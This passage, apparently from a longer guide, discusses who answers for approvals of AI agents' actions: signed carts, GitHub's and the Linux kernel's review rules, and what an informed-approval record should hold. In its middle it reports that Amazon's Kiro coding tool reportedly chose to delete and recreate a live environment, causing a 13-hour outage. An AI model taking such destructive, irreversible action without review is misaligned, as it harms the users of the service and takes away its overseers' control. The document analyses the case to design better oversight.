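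If the manager signed a cart with 2,000 boxes and the seller charged the firm for 20,000, comparing the signed cart with the charge would show the difference. If the signed cart listed 20,000, the seller would have strong evidence that the firm authorised that number. With an intent mandate, the dispute would be about whether the purchase met the mandate's conditions. A manager who forgot to specify the strength of the boxes would find it hard to object to single-wall ones.

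A signature doesn't prove that the manager read the cart, or even that the manager used the device. It also can't show that the agent compared the suppliers properly. The protocol provides evidence for a dispute, but contracts, payment rules and the law determine who bears the loss.

### Who may sign off at work

Employers and software projects can set stricter rules on approval than the law does. When GitHub launched its Copilot coding agent in 2025, it didn't let the developer who had given the agent a task give the required approval for the result. In a project that requires one approval, a second person therefore has to review the agent's change. Without this rule, a developer could approve an agent's code alone, although they would need a colleague's approval for code they wrote by hand.

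The rule guarantees only that a second reviewer has the opportunity to check the first developer's work. The reviewer may notice something the developer overlooked, but may also approve the work without reading it.

Contributors to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, add a "Signed-off-by" line with their name to certify that they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence. The kernel's guidance on AI coding assistants forbids agents to add this line, because only a human can make the certification. The person who submits the code must also review it and take full responsibility for it. Unlike GitHub's rule, the kernel's rule allows the developer who used the agent to sign off, but the kernel's maintainers still decide whether to accept the code.

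Amazon's account of an outage in December 2025 involves a different problem, which is how much an agent may do before anyone reviews its work. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Amazon Web Services engineers had let Kiro, the company's AI coding tool, change a live system. The tool reportedly decided to delete and recreate the system's environment, which led to a 13-hour interruption. Amazon said the incident affected one service, which customers use to track their spending, in one region.

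Amazon blamed "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, not AI. It said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected. The company argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change.

"User error" is an incomplete explanation, even if Amazon is right about the permissions. An employer decides what permissions its engineers have and whether one person can change a live system alone. Amazon responded by changing its own process, making peer review mandatory for access to live systems. Amazon also sells Kiro and ran the affected service, so it had an interest in not blaming the tool.

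Business software executives interviewed for ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?* also put most of the responsibility on whoever designs the process. Donna Wilczek of Basware, which makes invoice-processing software, says that "accountability follows ownership of the process, not proximity to the mistake". On this view, the executive who gave the agent its role answers for how the work is set up, while an employee who reviews one unusual invoice answers only for the decision they can actually make.

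Another executive in the article suggests that people who approve 99 per cent of an AI system's proposals are probably rubber-stamping them. As explained earlier, an approval rate alone can't show whether reviewers are careful. The article gives more useful advice when it says employees should be able to investigate a request and easily refuse it.

ITPro also recommends different rules for different steps in the same job. An agent might settle a small difference on an invoice by itself but send an unusual invoice to a person. A change to a supplier's bank details might need a check outside the agent's control. The mail-order firm could have someone phone supplier B on a number the firm already has, because a fraudster who can put false bank details in an email can also put a false phone number in it.

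### What a record of informed approval contains

For a dispute, a record that says only "approved by the manager, 10:05" is nearly useless. It should tie the approval to what was on the screen, as described earlier, and also show whether the manager was in a position to judge it. For the boxes, a useful record might look like this:

| What to record | Example | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
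| The approver's name, role and authority | The manager, who may approve orders up to $2,000 | Whether this person could approve the order for the firm |
| The exact action | 2,000 single-wall boxes from supplier B for $1,200, with the delivery address | Whether the agent did what the manager agreed to |
| The information and warnings on the screen | B's quote, the 15-kilogram limit, and a note that delivery charges are missing | What the manager could have known |
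| The checks before the decision | The manager opened B's quote and asked the warehouse about the weight | How the manager checked |
| The time and the workload | Opened at 10:02, answered at 10:05, with 19 other orders that day | Whether there was time for a proper check |
| The available answers | Approve, edit, reject, or ask a colleague | Whether the manager had a real choice |
| The agent's work before and after | Which quotes it opened, what it reported, and the supplier's confirmation | Whether the report was accurate and the agent placed the same order |

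The firm also needs evidence that the manager was competent to approve the order, such as a record of training on how the agent works and where it tends to fail. One record can cover many approvals, but the firm should update it when the agent or the manager's job changes.

Even a detailed record can't prove that a manager who opened a quote read it. A box marked "I have checked this order" adds little, because a hurried manager will tick it as readily as they press "approve". A short reason in the manager's own words, such as "The warehouse says no item for these boxes weighs more than 10 kg", is better evidence. It takes longer to write, so it makes sense only for large or risky orders.

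The record may also count against the firm. If it shows 120 requests in a day, it supports a manager who says that nobody could have checked them all. Some firms may therefore prefer to record only the name and the time, but they would then lack evidence for the days when the manager did check carefully.

Records of how long employees look at each screen are also personal data, so a firm has to consider whether it needs them and who may see them. It could keep the full record for orders that are expensive or hard to undo, and only the name, time and order for the rest. The AI Act requires logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, but that may be too short for this purpose, because someone injured by a product may not bring a claim until a year or more after the order.
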